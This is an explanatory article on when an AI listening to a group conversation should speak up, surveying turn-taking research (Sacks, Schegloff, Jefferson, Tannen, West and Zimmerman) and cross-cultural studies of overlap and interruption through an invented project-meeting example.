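# When an AI should step into a human conversation it is monitoring

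## What does it mean for an AI to step into a conversation?

Most conversational AI systems reply only when someone addresses them, by typing a question or saying a wake word. Others follow a conversation between people, in a video call or a group chat, and can contribute without being asked. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) described software that "decides when to respond and when to stay quiet", though the company began closing the feature in July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's Claude Meetings joins video calls as a participant and by default replies in writing, as Sugue reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (2026). *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that listens to a Zoom meeting and speaks aloud when the group has a fact wrong and does not notice.

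An assistant with a single user rarely has to decide whether to reply. Every typed message is meant for the assistant, but *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), which covers AI agents that work by ear, points out that most of the sound reaching a microphone is not. As Oh and colleagues note, ordinary voice assistants generally treat an utterance as a turn that calls for a response, yet among several people nearly every utterance is addressed to another person. *Cocktail-Talker* (2026), a study of voice agents in noisy company, therefore gives its model three possible actions: respond, listen (stay silent but keep following) and ignore (disregard speech or noise unrelated to the interaction). The test prompt in *When2Speak* (2026), a dataset on joining group conversations, reduces the choice to a single character at each turn, one for speaking and another for silence, so a system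 that stays silent has to choose silence again after every remark.

Whether an AI should step into a conversation depends on timing as well as on whether it has something useful to say. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of friends planning a trip by group chat while an AI has information about hotel prices. The AI distracts them if it speaks before they start discussing where to stay, and it is too late once they have chosen a hotel.

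Stepping in, which researchers mostly call intervening, means contributing unprompted to a conversation between humans. The contribution can be a spoken remark, a written note or a message to one person. Answering a question addressed to the AI does not count, even in a group. An AI that steps in interrupts if it starts in a way that someone present treats as cutting into another person's right to finish, and redirects if it moves the conversation to a different topic, question or person. It can do one without the other. For example, it might wait for a speaker to finish and then change the subject, or interrupt only to supply a figure the speaker is trying to find.

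### An invented meeting

In this invented example, Ines, Tom, Ruth and Karl are on a video call about a software project, and nobody is chairing it. Ines and Tom disagree about whether to shorten the testing, and they have begun to raise their voices and talk over each other. Ruth, who runs the tests, spoke often in the first ten minutes but has said nothing for the last five. During the argument, Tom gives the delivery date as 21 March, but the date in the project plan is 12 March. Nobody has corrected him, and Karl is typing up the notes. An AI is also on the call, with a microphone feed, access to the meeting chat and a copy of the plan.

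Whether any of this calls for outside help is a question for later. How the AI could get a turn to speak depends on how people get one.

### How people share out turns

The standard account of turn-taking comes from conversation analysis, which studies detailed transcripts of recorded everyday talk. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) starts from a few observable facts. Overwhelmingly, one person talks at a time, and overlaps are common but brief. Nobody fixes in advance who will speak, in what order or for how long, yet most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap or overlap.

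Their explanation begins with the units people build turns from. A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk before another speaker takes over, and it can be made of sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. "Who?" can be a whole turn. These units matter because a listener can tell, while one is still under way, roughly what it will take to finish it. In one of the recordings, a tourist supplies the word "huskies" and two other people repeat it at the same instant, each having worked out separately, without waiting for a silence, that the tourist was done.

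A transition-relevance place is a point where a unit could be complete, so the current turn may end and another person may properly begin. A speaker who gets a turn has a right to one unit. If nobody else starts at the end of it, the speaker can add a second unit, which ends in another such place. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversation in the Australian language Garrwa, cites an estimate that these openings ordinarily last about a fifth of a second.

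At each transition-relevance place the same rules apply, in this order:

- Rule 1a: if the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, that person has the right to talk and the duty to. Nobody else has either.
- Rule 1b: if the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone may self-select, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
- Rule 1c: if nobody self-selects, the current speaker may carry on, but need not.
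- Rule 2: if the current speaker does carry on, rules 1a to 1c apply afresh at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until someone else takes over.

The ordering prevents a single turn from producing two legitimate next speakers, which could happen if selection and self-selection were both open at once. A speaker usually selects someone by asking a question while naming or looking at them. *Expanded transition spaces* adds touch, and questions that only one person present knows enough to answer. For example, "Did Friday's tests pass?" selects Ruth without naming her if only she knows the result.

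An AI that speaks up unprompted is self-selecting. It may properly do so only under rule 1b, when the last speaker has not chosen who speaks next, so it first has to work out whether they have. It can often hear this. Predicting who will speak when the floor is open to everybody is much harder, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, using a corpus of typed group chats. About 95% of the messages were addressed to everyone and 5% to a particular person. Given the last five messages, the language model GPT-4o named the next speaker correctly 70% of the time after a message to one person and 12% of the time after a message to everyone, where random guessing would score about 13%. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one might do better, but the explanation Liu and colleagues offer does not depend on the model's skill. They suggest that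 people self-select because of what they happen to know, want or care about, and that little of this is in the transcript.

In a two-person conversation, a listener who lets an opening pass can count on another, but in a larger group somebody else may take the opening and hand the turn to a third person. Sacks and colleagues noticed that the previous speaker tends to speak next, partly because small questions like "what?" and "where?" return the turn to that person. They observed that this bias, if unchecked, would leave out one person in a group of three and two in a group of four. It could be enough to explain Ruth's five minutes of silence, if Ines and Tom keep returning the turn to each other and Ruth never starts soon enough. She could also be upset, bored or reading the test results.

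Corrections also follow the rules of turn-taking. Repair is the general term for how speakers fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Most repair happens within the turn where the trouble arose, so speakers usually correct themselves. Sacks and colleagues found that when someone else makes the correction, they wait until the turn is complete. Someone who knows that Tom has the date wrong would ordinarily let him finish.

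All this describes ordinary conversation. In a chaired meeting, the chairperson may speak first and again after each other speaker, and can use those turns to choose who speaks next. In a debate, the order of every turn is fixed beforehand. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* draws a comparison with press conferences, where many people ask questions and one person answers. The rights to speak are different in a chaired meeting, so an AI there might reasonably rely on the chair to give it a turn.

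### Why a pause is not an open invitation

An AI can interrupt even when nobody is talking, because a silence may be part of someone's turn. Sacks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of silence. A pause falls within a turn, and others initially leave it alone. A gap comes after a point where the turn could be complete, and people try to keep it short. A lapse is a longer silence that develops when nobody has selected a next speaker and nobody chooses to speak.

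Suppose Ines asks Ruth whether one week of testing would be enough, and two seconds go by. Under rule 1a the turn is Ruth's, so the others will hear the silence as a delay in her answer. They may also draw conclusions from it. *Whose turn is it anyway?*, a study of talk over video links, describes how speakers treat such a silence as a refusal or a sign that an awkward reply is coming. An AI that filled the silence would take Ruth's turn and remove a hesitation that was informative to Ines.

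No one can classify a silence with certainty as it begins. If Tom stops at the end of a sentence and then resumes, what seemed to be a gap between speakers was a pause within his turn. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) examined six unscripted two-person video calls in Turkish, totaling just under two hours. It compared 578 silences at the end of a turn with 633 after which the same person went on talking, so slightly more than half were pauses within a turn. Of those 633, 297 lasted longer than half a second, which is about the length of silence that many voice systems treat as the end of a turn. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which covers systems that listen while they speak, warns that a fixed threshold of around 500 milliseconds makes a system respond too early, since a person who says "I want to..." and stops has clearly not finished. Six calls in one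 language are a small sample, and two-person calls are the easy case because it is clear who speaks next once a turn has ended.

Even a true lapse does not always need to be filled. In one of the 1974 transcripts, two people sit through silences of 14 and 90 seconds on either side of a compliment about a sweater.

### Cue, proxy and trigger

A cue is anything observable in a conversation that bears on whether help is needed. Tom's wrong date, the raised voices and Ruth's silence are all cues. A proxy is a measurable signal that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. A trigger is the rule that turns one or more cues into a decision to step in.

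In the invented meeting, the chain might start with Ines and Tom talking at once. Software on the call counts overlaps, or stretches in which two or more people speak at the same time, and finds eleven in a minute. The designers cannot measure hostility, so they use the overlap count as a proxy for it and have set the trigger at ten. The count has passed ten, so the AI speaks and suggests that everyone slow down.

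Each link can fail separately. The count may be wrong, or it may include the "uh-huh" of a listener who doesn't want to take over. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* reports that simple voice detectors mistake this sound for an attempt to break in. Even if the count is right, Ines and Tom may be enjoying themselves, since there are several types of overlap and many are friendly. Or they may be furious with each other and still not want to hear from the software.

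Researchers who study people have also used such proxies. The social psychologist Robert Bales wrote in 1970 that the time a member of a small group spends talking is practically a direct index of the power that person has tried to exercise. Sacks and colleagues quoted the passage and urged caution, because the bias towards the previous speaker can skew the shares of talk regardless of what anyone is trying to do. Catching the wrong delivery date takes far less guesswork, because software can compare 21 March with the plan directly instead of relying on a proxy.

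### What the AI could do

Silence and speech are the extremes of a longer list. Oh and colleagues built several of the options in between into Jarvis, including waiting for people to correct themselves, raising a hand and showing the source on screen. In the invented meeting the AI could:

- say nothing and go on listening;
- wait a few turns for somebody to correct the date, and act only if nobody does;
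- speak at the next transition-relevance place where the current speaker has selected no one;
- cut in before Ines or Tom has finished;
- raise a hand on the call and speak once someone gives it the floor;
- put the relevant line of the project plan on screen;
- post the correct date in the meeting chat;
- write privately to one person: to Tom about the date, to Karl before the notes go out, or to Ruth to ask whether she wants to come in;
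- redirect the talk, by proposing that the group settle the delivery date first or by asking Ruth aloud what she thinks.

People can read a chat message when they choose, but a spoken remark, as Oh and colleagues put it, uses up shared airtime and displaces whoever might have spoken next. Asking Ruth a question aloud also selects her as the next speaker. Under rule 1a, she would then have to answer or leave a silence that the other three would attribute to her.

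## When two people talk at once, is one interrupting the other?

When two people talk at once, often neither is interrupting the other. Most overlaps end within two or three syllables, and the people involved rarely remark on them. Calling something an interruption is a judgement about conduct, which people sometimes make even when no voices have overlapped. Anywhere from none to all of the eleven overlaps that the software counted between Ines and Tom might have been interruptions.

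The turn-taking rules of 1974 give the turn to whoever starts first, but they don't cover two people who start at the same instant, or someone who starts just as the current speaker decides to carry on. In *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000), Emanuel Schegloff, who co-wrote the 1974 rules, describes what people do once they find themselves talking at once. Most of his examples come from recordings of ordinary American talk, such as phone calls, a family car journey and banter in a New York used-furniture store. He discusses the word "interruption" itself in a companion chapter, *Accounts of Conduct in Interaction* (2002).

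### Four kinds of overlap that rarely cause trouble

Schegloff begins by setting aside four kinds of simultaneous talk in which the speakers do not act as rivals for the turn.

- Terminal overlaps: the next speaker starts just as the current one is finishing. On a phone call between two friends, Ava says "Definitely not" and then tacks on "married", by which time Bee has already begun her reply.
- Continuers: a listener makes a small sound such as "mm hm" to show that they know the speaker has more to say. In the same call, Ava's "mm hm" coincides with the first two syllables of Bee's next sentence, and Bee simply carries on.
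- Invited help: one person comes into another's unfinished turn to further it, by supplying a missing word or completing the sentence. Bee, telling Ava about an expensive art book that she almost dropped, says that for twenty dollars she had better "hold onto it". Ava ends the sentence for her at the same moment, with "not drop it".
- Choral talk: people laugh, greet, say goodbye or offer congratulations together. If Karl told the meeting he was getting married, his three colleagues would not queue up to congratulate him.

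Simultaneous talk in separate conversations does not count as overlap, because the expectation of one speaker at a time applies within a single conversation. Four people are enough for a conversation to split. If Ruth asks Karl something while Ines is talking to Tom, and Karl answers, there are two conversations with one speaker in each, although a single microphone would pick up two voices at once.

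Any of the four kinds of overlap can become a problem if one of the speakers starts to treat it as one. For example, when a colleague comes in slightly early, which would normally be a terminal overlap, the speaker may raise their voice to keep the turn.

### How speakers settle who goes on

When two people do want the same turn, they work out who gets it using a set of methods that Schegloff calls an overlap resolution device. A competing speaker may suddenly get louder or higher in pitch, speed up or slow down, cut a word off, stretch a sound, or repeat what they have just said. Schegloff argues that speakers use these methods deliberately, or at least to good effect, because they occur at particular places in the overlap. This includes the ones that sound like stumbles, which might otherwise be explained by the difficulty of talking while listening.

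For example, a speaker who senses that someone is about to come in speeds up, leaving no room for the other person to start. Once the other person has started, the speaker slows down. In the furniture store, a man called Mike does both in one sentence. He rushes through the beginning, then drags out the end when another man begins to talk over it.

Stretched sounds tend to come near the end of the other person's turn. Bee is partway through the word "city" when she hears that Ava is almost done. She holds the "s" until Ava finishes, then repeats the whole clause with nobody talking over it. A listener who heard only Bee's side might think she had forgotten what she was saying.

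Speakers make these moves beat by beat, where a beat is roughly a syllable. Suppose two people start together. After one beat, each has heard the other and can stop, carry on normally or begin to compete. After the second, each knows what the other chose and can respond. Many overlaps end after one beat because somebody drops out, and many of the others end within a beat of one speaker starting to compete. Schegloff observes that the vast majority are down to one speaker by the third beat. He gives no percentage, but the observation is plausible because a lot of overlaps are misjudged starts in which neither person has much invested.

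### A broken window, step by step

A short exchange in the furniture store shows most of this at work. James is the janitor of an apartment building where somebody broke a window while he was out. Vic, a janitor nearby, cleaned up the glass and met the likely culprit. James has asked Vic several times to help identify the person, and Vic has several times agreed. In standard spelling, the exchange goes like this:

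1. James is finishing a sentence about the office sending a man to replace the glass. He apparently notices that Vic is about to speak, and he says his last word, "in", suddenly louder and higher, to head Vic off.
2. It doesn't work. Vic says "Well", and James moves on to the culprit: "But this person that did it".
3. Vic starts to say "If I see the person" while James is on the word "person". They are now talking at once.
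4. James gets sharply louder on "did it". Vic reaches the end of his clause, which plainly needs a second half, and does not go on.
5. James is now the only one speaking but is still loud as he begins to say that the culprit must be "taken care of". He stretches a word, takes a breath and drops back to his earlier volume.

The drop in volume matters because the overlap had excused the loudness. Schegloff points out that a person who keeps shouting after the other speaker has stopped risks sounding angry, drunk or coarse.

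A moment later Vic tries again with "Well James, if I see the person", and this time he gets further. He is apparently starting to offer the help that James has been asking for, and James is loud for hardly longer than the overlap lasts. Someone judging only by sound would still conclude that Vic broke in and James shouted him down.

### What longer overlaps reveal

If neither speaker gives way after three or four beats, at least one of them probably has a reason to want that particular turn, but a listener can't tell the reason from how loudly they talk. In the family car, Anne says that as a young woman she bought six pairs of shoes every six months and owned about a hundred. Her husband Dick says she has exaggerated slightly, and she tells him he may as well call her a liar. Dick and their daughter Deb then talk at once, each getting louder than the other, until Dick is nearly shouting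 the word "centipede". He is joking that Anne needed a hundred pairs because she has a hundred feet, while Deb is assuring her mother that it isn't a question of lying.

Schegloff reads both speakers as at least partly trying to smooth things over. Neither can wait, because wordplay falls flat if it comes late and reassurance should come right after the hurt. So the fiercest competition for the turn in that stretch of talk was between two people trying to calm a third.

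The person who stops doesn't necessarily lose, either. At a dinner, Kathy is explaining her weaving to a guest when she and her husband Dave end up talking at once. She stops, lets him finish, and starts again. The guest's next question is about weaving, and nobody ever takes up Dave's point. Other speakers keep talking at their normal volume, as if no one else had spoken. Their speech has none of the usual audible signs of competition, but Schegloff suggests that this may be the strongest stance of all.

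### Why "interruption" is a complaint

This is partly why Schegloff avoids "interruption" as a technical term. He argues in the 2002 chapter that "overlap" only describes two people talking at once, while to call something an interruption is to complain about it. The complaint depends on where the second speaker came in, but also on who had a claim to speak, what each of them was saying, and whether anyone present has grounds to object.

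Careful timing doesn't always prevent an interruption, because the previous speaker can continue a turn that seemed finished. Bee tells Ava that she was thinking all day on the train, and trails off with a laugh. Ava takes her to be finished and begins to reply. Bee then continues her earlier sentence with words about going into the city, and Ava now appears to have started in the middle of it. In a student dormitory, Mark lists the work he has to do and stops. Karen waits 0.8 seconds before mentioning a paper of her own, and has barely begun when Mark adds "in that film class". Karen did nothing wrong by the ordinary rules, and an AI that waited just as politely could end up in the same position.

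Many starts that look invasive in a transcript also have an innocent explanation. Gail Jefferson, the third author of the 1974 rules, collected overlaps and sorted them by where they began. In Schegloff's summary of the results, people start near a point where the turn could be complete, once they have grasped what the speaker is getting at, or when the speaker falters. Together, these cover practically any point in a turn. But Schegloff still thinks a start is more open to complaint the further it is from a possible ending.

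Schegloff describes spoken complaints about being interrupted as extremely rare in ordinary conversation. He suggests that people who think otherwise are remembering the few times someone objected, which are more memorable than the many times nobody did.

### Reading an action through the next response

If timing can't identify an interruption, researchers can look at what the participants do next, as conversation analysts do. A turn usually responds to the one before it, so it shows how the speaker understood that turn. Suppose Ruth asks Karl, "Do you have the project plan?" and he sends it to her. His response shows that he took her question as a request. If she only wanted to know whether he had a copy, she can correct him in the next turn. Sacks and colleagues called this a proof procedure in 1974 because it lets analysts check their interpretation against the one the participants displayed.

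An exchange between two friends, Nancy and Emma, shows how the test works on an overlap. Nancy is talking about a man she has met, and has got as far as "So we were sitting in" when Emma bursts out that Nancy's life is changing. Nancy answers with a long, loud "yeah". Emma came in where the sentence could not have been complete, but Nancy's response accepts the outburst as sharing in her good news, so this would be a cooperative interruption, if it counts as an interruption at all.

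A speaker can also fail the test without cutting anyone off. In the furniture store, Mike asks Joe, the owner, how a hassock differs from an ottoman. Joe and Vic start to answer at the same time, when neither is in the middle of a turn. Mike tells Vic, "Wait a minute, I didn't ask you", and Joe repeats his answer alone. Mike had selected Joe to speak next, so Vic was taking Joe's turn. An AI that answered a question put to Ruth would likewise be taking hers.

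Most reactions are less blunt, and they differ in what they give away:

- A speaker who goes back and repeats their own sentence from the start treats it as possibly lost in the overlap.
- A reply to what the other person said during the overlap shows that its speaker heard it.
- "Huh?" treats the other person's words as lost, though it may only mean that the listener was attending to someone else.
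- An apology treats one's own start as something the other could object to. In a 1988 television interview, Dan Rather begins speaking when George Bush, then vice president, seems to have finished. Bush continues, and Rather says that he "didn't mean to step on your line there".

The test is weak because people can hide their reactions. Someone who objects to an interruption has to use their turn to do it and may start an argument, which makes them even less likely to get back to what they were saying. They may instead wince, exchange a look with a sympathizer, or tell a friend about it the next day. Schegloff concedes that to argue that somebody was interrupted and let it pass, a researcher needs criteria that do not depend on a protest.

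### Interrupting someone who has fallen silent

A person can interrupt without any overlap by speaking when someone has paused mid-turn, or has paused partway through something longer than a sentence, such as a story. Schegloff describes children who have learned not to talk while someone else is talking, and who are bewildered when they speak up in a quiet room and are told they are interrupting. They had not realized that the story was still going on.

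*Measuring Interruption* (Okamoto, Rashotte and Smith-Lovin, 2002) gives an example from a group of students playing a jury. One student pauses for three seconds and then carries on. Later in the same turn, the student says that a convicted man might show signs of improvement with parole, then pauses for two seconds, and another student comes in to disagree. The first student may not have finished this time either. The example illustrates a scale by Stephen Murray, a critic of mechanical definitions of interruption. Murray's scale puts starting to speak during a pause at the mild end. The most serious offense is cutting people off before they have made their first point in the conversation.

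People can disagree about who interrupted whom. *Interpreting Interruption in Conversation* (Tannen, 1989) discusses two sisters, Dara and Stephanie, who are explaining a tongue twister to their brother's dinner guest, Max. He breaks in between sentences, without any overlap, to tell them what the famous tongue twister is. Dara cuts in to say that theirs is the same kind of thing, and Max complains, "You keep interrupting me." Someone who looked only for overlap would side with Max. Tannen points out that his own turn can easily count as an interruption of the girls, who had not finished explaining.

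### Counting interruptions by position

In *Sex roles, interruptions, and silences in conversation*, Zimmerman and West (1975) used the 1974 rules to compare how often men and women interrupted and fell silent. They found marked differences, which they related to power and dominance. Their method, which they set out again in *Women's Place in Everyday Talk* (West and Zimmerman, 1977), depends on where the second speaker starts. They code a start just before a transition-relevance place as an overlap, a narrower sense of the word than the one used here, and any earlier start as an interruption. In a later version, a start counted as an interruption only if it was more than two syllables from the nearest point where the turn could begin or end.

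There is a real argument for inferring dominance from where in a turn the second speaker starts. A start near the end of the turn can be a small timing error, which ordinary turn-taking is bound to produce, but a start deep inside a sentence is much harder to explain that way. The turn-taking rules don't favor any sort of speaker, so if one sort makes nearly all the deep starts, the cause must lie outside the rules. In the recordings of conversations between a man and a woman, men made 46 of the 48 interruptions, though a 1993 review of the later research did not find that men interrupt more. Between parents and children in a doctor's office, parents made 12 of the 14 interruptions.

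West and Zimmerman's most persuasive evidence is a single conversation in which a man repeatedly talks over a woman. She asks how his paper is coming along, then tries to tell him about something of her own. He talks over her to ask for a cigarette, then to ask for a match, then to thank her, and finally to say that he has to go. She never finishes a sentence about it. One of these starts might have been a misjudgement, but four in a row look like indifference at best, whether or not she protests. West and Zimmerman also note that repeatedly talking over someone prevents a topic from developing, which an observer can see in the transcript without guessing at anyone's motives.

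Another of West and Zimmerman's examples is weaker. A woman is mid-sentence about her physics professor when the man says "Don't touch that", because she is leafing through his notebook and he has arranged it the way he wants. West and Zimmerman treat this as a display of control. Tannen replies that many people would think he was entitled to stop her at once, before she did any more damage. His words come at the same point in her sentence on either reading.

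Tannen also objects more generally that an interruption takes two people, since one must start and the other must stop. Students in one of her classes counted the overlaps in casual conversations they had recorded, and judged about three quarters of the overlaps to be cooperative. This was a class exercise, not a controlled study, though the students had the advantage of knowing the conversations. The result suggests that a researcher who read every overlap as a bid for control would be wrong most of the time. West and Zimmerman themselves acknowledge that some simultaneous speech is not disruptive, and that their conversations were not a random sample, because they had picked out stretches of talk with repeated silences or simultaneous speech.

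### What each method can show

Unlike close reading, counting by position lets different coders apply the same rule to large numbers of transcripts and compare groups of people, including people who never object to anything. Okamoto and colleagues tested whether the results match human judgement by coding 86 group discussions twice, once by position and once using Murray's method, in which judges from a similar background to the speakers take account of what everyone is saying. A factor analysis, which checks whether several measures move together, indicated that both methods were measuring the same underlying thing. However, the judges' gender and subculture affected what they regarded as an interruption.

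So a count by position can be a reasonable guide to how much interrupting there is across many conversations, but it is much less reliable for a particular moment. Emma's delighted outburst would count as an interruption, while the student who came in during a two-second pause would not, because nobody was speaking then.

Reading the next response can establish how Nancy took Emma's outburst, but it is slow, and using it to produce a rate for a whole population would take a great deal of work. Schegloff compares the statistical studies to the finding that smoking is associated with cancer. The association may be robust, but one still wants to know the mechanism. He credits one of the studies, *Interruptions in Group Discussion* (Smith-Lovin and Brody, 1989), with effectively separating the influence of gender, power and the mix of men and women in a group, but he thinks it lacks an account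 of how the speakers produce the result, syllable by syllable. This is a reason to use both methods, but an AI deciding whether to speak needs the close reading more, because it has to be right about one conversation.

### What a recording settles, and what it leaves open

Suppose the AI on the video call has a clean audio track for each person and an accurate transcript. It could answer some questions about an overlap from those alone, but others depend on how people react, and only some reactions are audible.

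| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Were two people speaking at once, and for how long? | The audio |
| Did either become louder, higher, faster or slower? | The audio, compared with how that person normally speaks |
| Could the first speaker's turn have been complete when the second began? | The words and intonation, though the first speaker may add more afterwards |
| Were they in the same conversation? | Whom each was addressing, which may depend on gaze |
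| Did the overlap make anything hard to hear? | Partly the audio, but mainly whether someone says "huh?" or repeats a sentence |
| Did the second speaker help or get in the way? | What both were saying, and how the first speaker responded |
| Did anyone feel interrupted? | Their reaction, if they let it show, or their own account |

The answers also come at different times. Say Ines starts talking while Tom is halfway through a sentence about the testing. Software could tell almost immediately that both were talking and that Tom had not finished, but to learn whether he minded, it would have to wait for what he did next. He might say "exactly" and build on her point, or he might restart his sentence. If he says nothing, the recording won't show whether he minded.

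## How do culture and relationship change what overlap means?

Whether Tom minds when Ines talks over him depends partly on what he is used to. Some people join in before a speaker has finished to show that they are listening, and others find this rude. It also matters whether Ines is an old friend or his new boss. There is evidence that both matter, but much of it comes from small samples, and people within a group often differ more from each other than the groups do.

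### A Thanksgiving dinner in 1978

Tannen's *New York Jewish Conversational Style* (1981) is a close study of a 1978 Thanksgiving dinner in Oakland, California. Tannen taped two and a half hours of conversation among six people, including herself. Tannen, the host Kurt, and his brother Peter were New Yorkers of East European Jewish background. David and Chad came from Los Angeles, and Sally grew up in England.

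Tannen had meant to describe each person's individual style, but the three New Yorkers shared so many habits that she ended up treating them as a group. In their style, which she later called high-involvement, they:

- talked fast and left hardly any pause between turns, because they took silence as a lack of rapport;
- talked along with the speaker to show enthusiasm;
- asked personal questions abruptly and changed the topic without any lead-in;
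- raised a topic again if nobody took it up, several times if necessary;
- answered a personal remark with one about themselves;
- exaggerated changes in pitch, volume and tone of voice.

David, a sign language interpreter, was explaining the sign that people in Berkeley use for Christmas when Tannen asked, loudly and before he had quite finished, whether he figured out the link between a sign and its meaning or somebody told him. He hesitated. She thought her question had been unclear, so she spoke again to explain it, and he paused for longer. When he asked whether she meant him or a deaf person, she replied, "Yeah. You. You." He had only just answered when Peter asked him another question.

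Tannen and Peter were trying to show interest, but David felt "caught off guard" and "on the spot". Each time he hesitated, they asked another quick question, which made him hesitate more. Tannen calls this complementary schismogenesis, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term for a pattern in which each side responds to the other by doing more of what the other finds difficult.

Later she turned to Peter and asked, just as suddenly, "Do you read?" The question caught him off guard too, and he repeated it, but then he told her about the novel he was reading. Soon they were talking over each other about how little they slept and how they ate. Peter needed three attempts to say that he slept only five or six hours a night. In this style, listeners are expected to show enthusiasm, and speakers are trusted to find room for themselves. This fits Tannen's point that an interruption takes two people,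 since a listener who talks over the speaker expects the speaker to keep talking.

She also observes that New Yorkers of this background often feel embarrassed when they hear a recording of a conversation they thoroughly enjoyed. They too believe it is rude to interrupt. If she is right, people asked afterwards about an overlap may judge it by a rule they happily ignored during the conversation.

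Tannen analyzed one dinner with six people, including herself, which is too little to establish how a whole city talks. She played the tape to the other guests, and their comments confirmed that each group had misunderstood the other's intentions. But David, Chad and Sally never talk among themselves on the tape without a New Yorker, so it doesn't show how they would have talked on their own. Her impression was that New Yorkers of other backgrounds and Jews from elsewhere use many of the same devices, and that some New York Jews use few of them.

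### Counting helpful and unhelpful interruptions

A larger study, *Cooperative and Intrusive Interruptions in Inter- and Intracultural Dyadic Discourse* (Li, 2001), compared Chinese and Canadian students at a Canadian university. Forty same-sex pairs acted out a visit to the doctor, talking for about five and a half minutes on average. The "patient" had memorized a case history, and the "doctor" had a list of things to find out. There were ten pairs in each of four conditions: both Canadian, both Chinese, and the two mixed combinations.

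Four scorers watched the videos and counted an interruption as successful if the second speaker cut off the first mid-utterance and completed their own utterance. It failed if the first speaker kept the floor or both finished. Coming in during a pause also counted if, for example, the first speaker's lips were still moving.

The scorers then sorted the successful interruptions into cooperative and intrusive ones. Cooperative interruptions agreed with the speaker, helped with a word or idea, or asked for clarification. Intrusive ones disagreed, took the floor, changed the topic, or summarized what the speaker was saying in a way that made it seem unimportant. The scorers' counts agreed closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93.

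| Pair | Cooperative | Intrusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Canadian | 4.04 | 6.93 | 1.34 |
| Both Chinese | 13.41 | 3.68 | 0.00 |
| Canadian doctor, Chinese patient | 5.85 | 7.15 | 2.74 |
| Chinese doctor, Canadian patient | 4.04 | 7.49 | 4.09 |

These are average rates, adjusted for how long people talked, not the number of interruptions in a typical conversation. Across all 40 conversations, there were 132 cooperative, 109 intrusive and 35 failed interruptions, plus six that fitted neither type.

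The clearest result is the Chinese pairs' rate of cooperative interruptions, 13.41. They made significantly more cooperative interruptions than intrusive ones, and more cooperative interruptions than any of the other three sets of pairs. The evidence that Canadians are intrusive is much weaker. Canadian pairs had a higher rate of intrusive than cooperative interruptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Intrusive interruptions also did not differ significantly between the four conditions, though with only ten pairs in each, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The pairs also varied widely. Among the Canadians, the standard deviation of the intrusive rate, a measure of how far pairs typically were from the average, was 7.89, which is larger than the average itself.

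Li argues that the Chinese students in mixed pairs switched to their partners' more intrusive style, and calls the support for this "unequivocal", which seems too strong. Intrusive interruptions significantly outnumbered cooperative ones in only one of the two mixed conditions, and Chinese patients intruded on Canadian doctors at almost the same rate as on Chinese ones (1.74 and 1.78). Their rate of cooperative interruption, however, fell from 7.33 to 2.70. Language could explain the drop, because the Chinese pairs spoke Mandarin while everyone else spoke English, and it is harder to supply somebody's missing word in a second language. Including Chinese pairs who spoke English would have helped to separate the effect of the language from that of the partner.

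Failed interruptions were more common in the mixed pairs, which suggests that these students had more trouble coordinating their turns. They still seem to have liked each other. On a scale from 0 to 6, students of both nationalities rated their enjoyment at around 5 and their willingness to talk again above 5. An AI that treated failed interruptions as a sign of a bad conversation would have misjudged many of these students' conversations.

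Sorting interruptions by function also leaves out how the other person took them. Tannen's questions to David would probably count as clarification, and so as cooperative, even though they made him uncomfortable. A strict scorer might have called it floor taking when she told Peter that she, too, hardly ever read.

### Japanese and English

Li took the distinction between cooperative and intrusive interruptions from Kumiko Murata's *Intrusive or Co-operative?* (1994), which compared conversations in Japanese and English. Li reports that Japanese speakers in Murata's study usually interrupted cooperatively but became more intrusive when they spoke English with Americans. If people interrupt differently depending on the language or the partner, their nationality isn't enough to predict how they will interrupt.

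Takeda reports in *Overlaps in collaboration adjustments* that the activity matters too. The participants were 11 pairs of Japanese women and 11 pairs of American women, all students speaking their own language. Each pair chatted for about five minutes about something surprising, then arranged 15 picture cards into a story. Takeda counted only overlaps in cooperative talk, including listener responses such as "yeah".

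| | Japanese chat | American chat | Japanese card task | American card task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps per minute | 13.25 | 6.68 | 9.29 | 6.12 |
| Overlaps per turn | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

When chatting, the Japanese pairs overlapped about twice as often per minute as the Americans, but they also took nearly twice as many turns, so their rate of overlap per turn was almost the same. Depending on the measure, a researcher could accurately report that Japanese speakers overlap far more than Americans or that they overlap about equally often.

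In both languages there were significantly fewer overlaps per turn in the card task, and people used them differently. Most overlaps in the Japanese chats were small listener responses, which fell from 7.33 a minute in the chats to 1.36 in the task. Instead, the Japanese women began to repeat each other's words as they were spoken, which they had hardly done in the chats. For example, two women working out what a character does in one picture said "jumps and lands" almost in unison. The Americans did this less and more often showed agreement with a "yeah". Since the same women did both activities, neither their culture nor their personalities can explain why their behavior changed. The results don't cover men, strangers or people who are arguing.

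### Ten languages and a shared preference

Speakers of all ten languages studied by Stivers and colleagues (2009) generally avoided overlap and kept silences short, although studies of cultural style can make it sound as though some societies don't expect people to speak one at a time. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* tested that impression with recordings of languages from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities, measuring the time between a yes-or-no question and its answer.

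The average across the whole sample was 208 milliseconds, or about a fifth of a second, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. The average for each language, as listed in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, was within about a quarter of a second of that:

| Language | Average time before the answer (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
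| Japanese | 7 |
| Tzeltal (Mexico) | 67 |
| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 71 |
| Dutch | 108 |
| Korean | 182 |
| English | 236 |
| Italian | 309 |
| Lao | 419 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (Namibia) | 423 |
| Danish | 468 |

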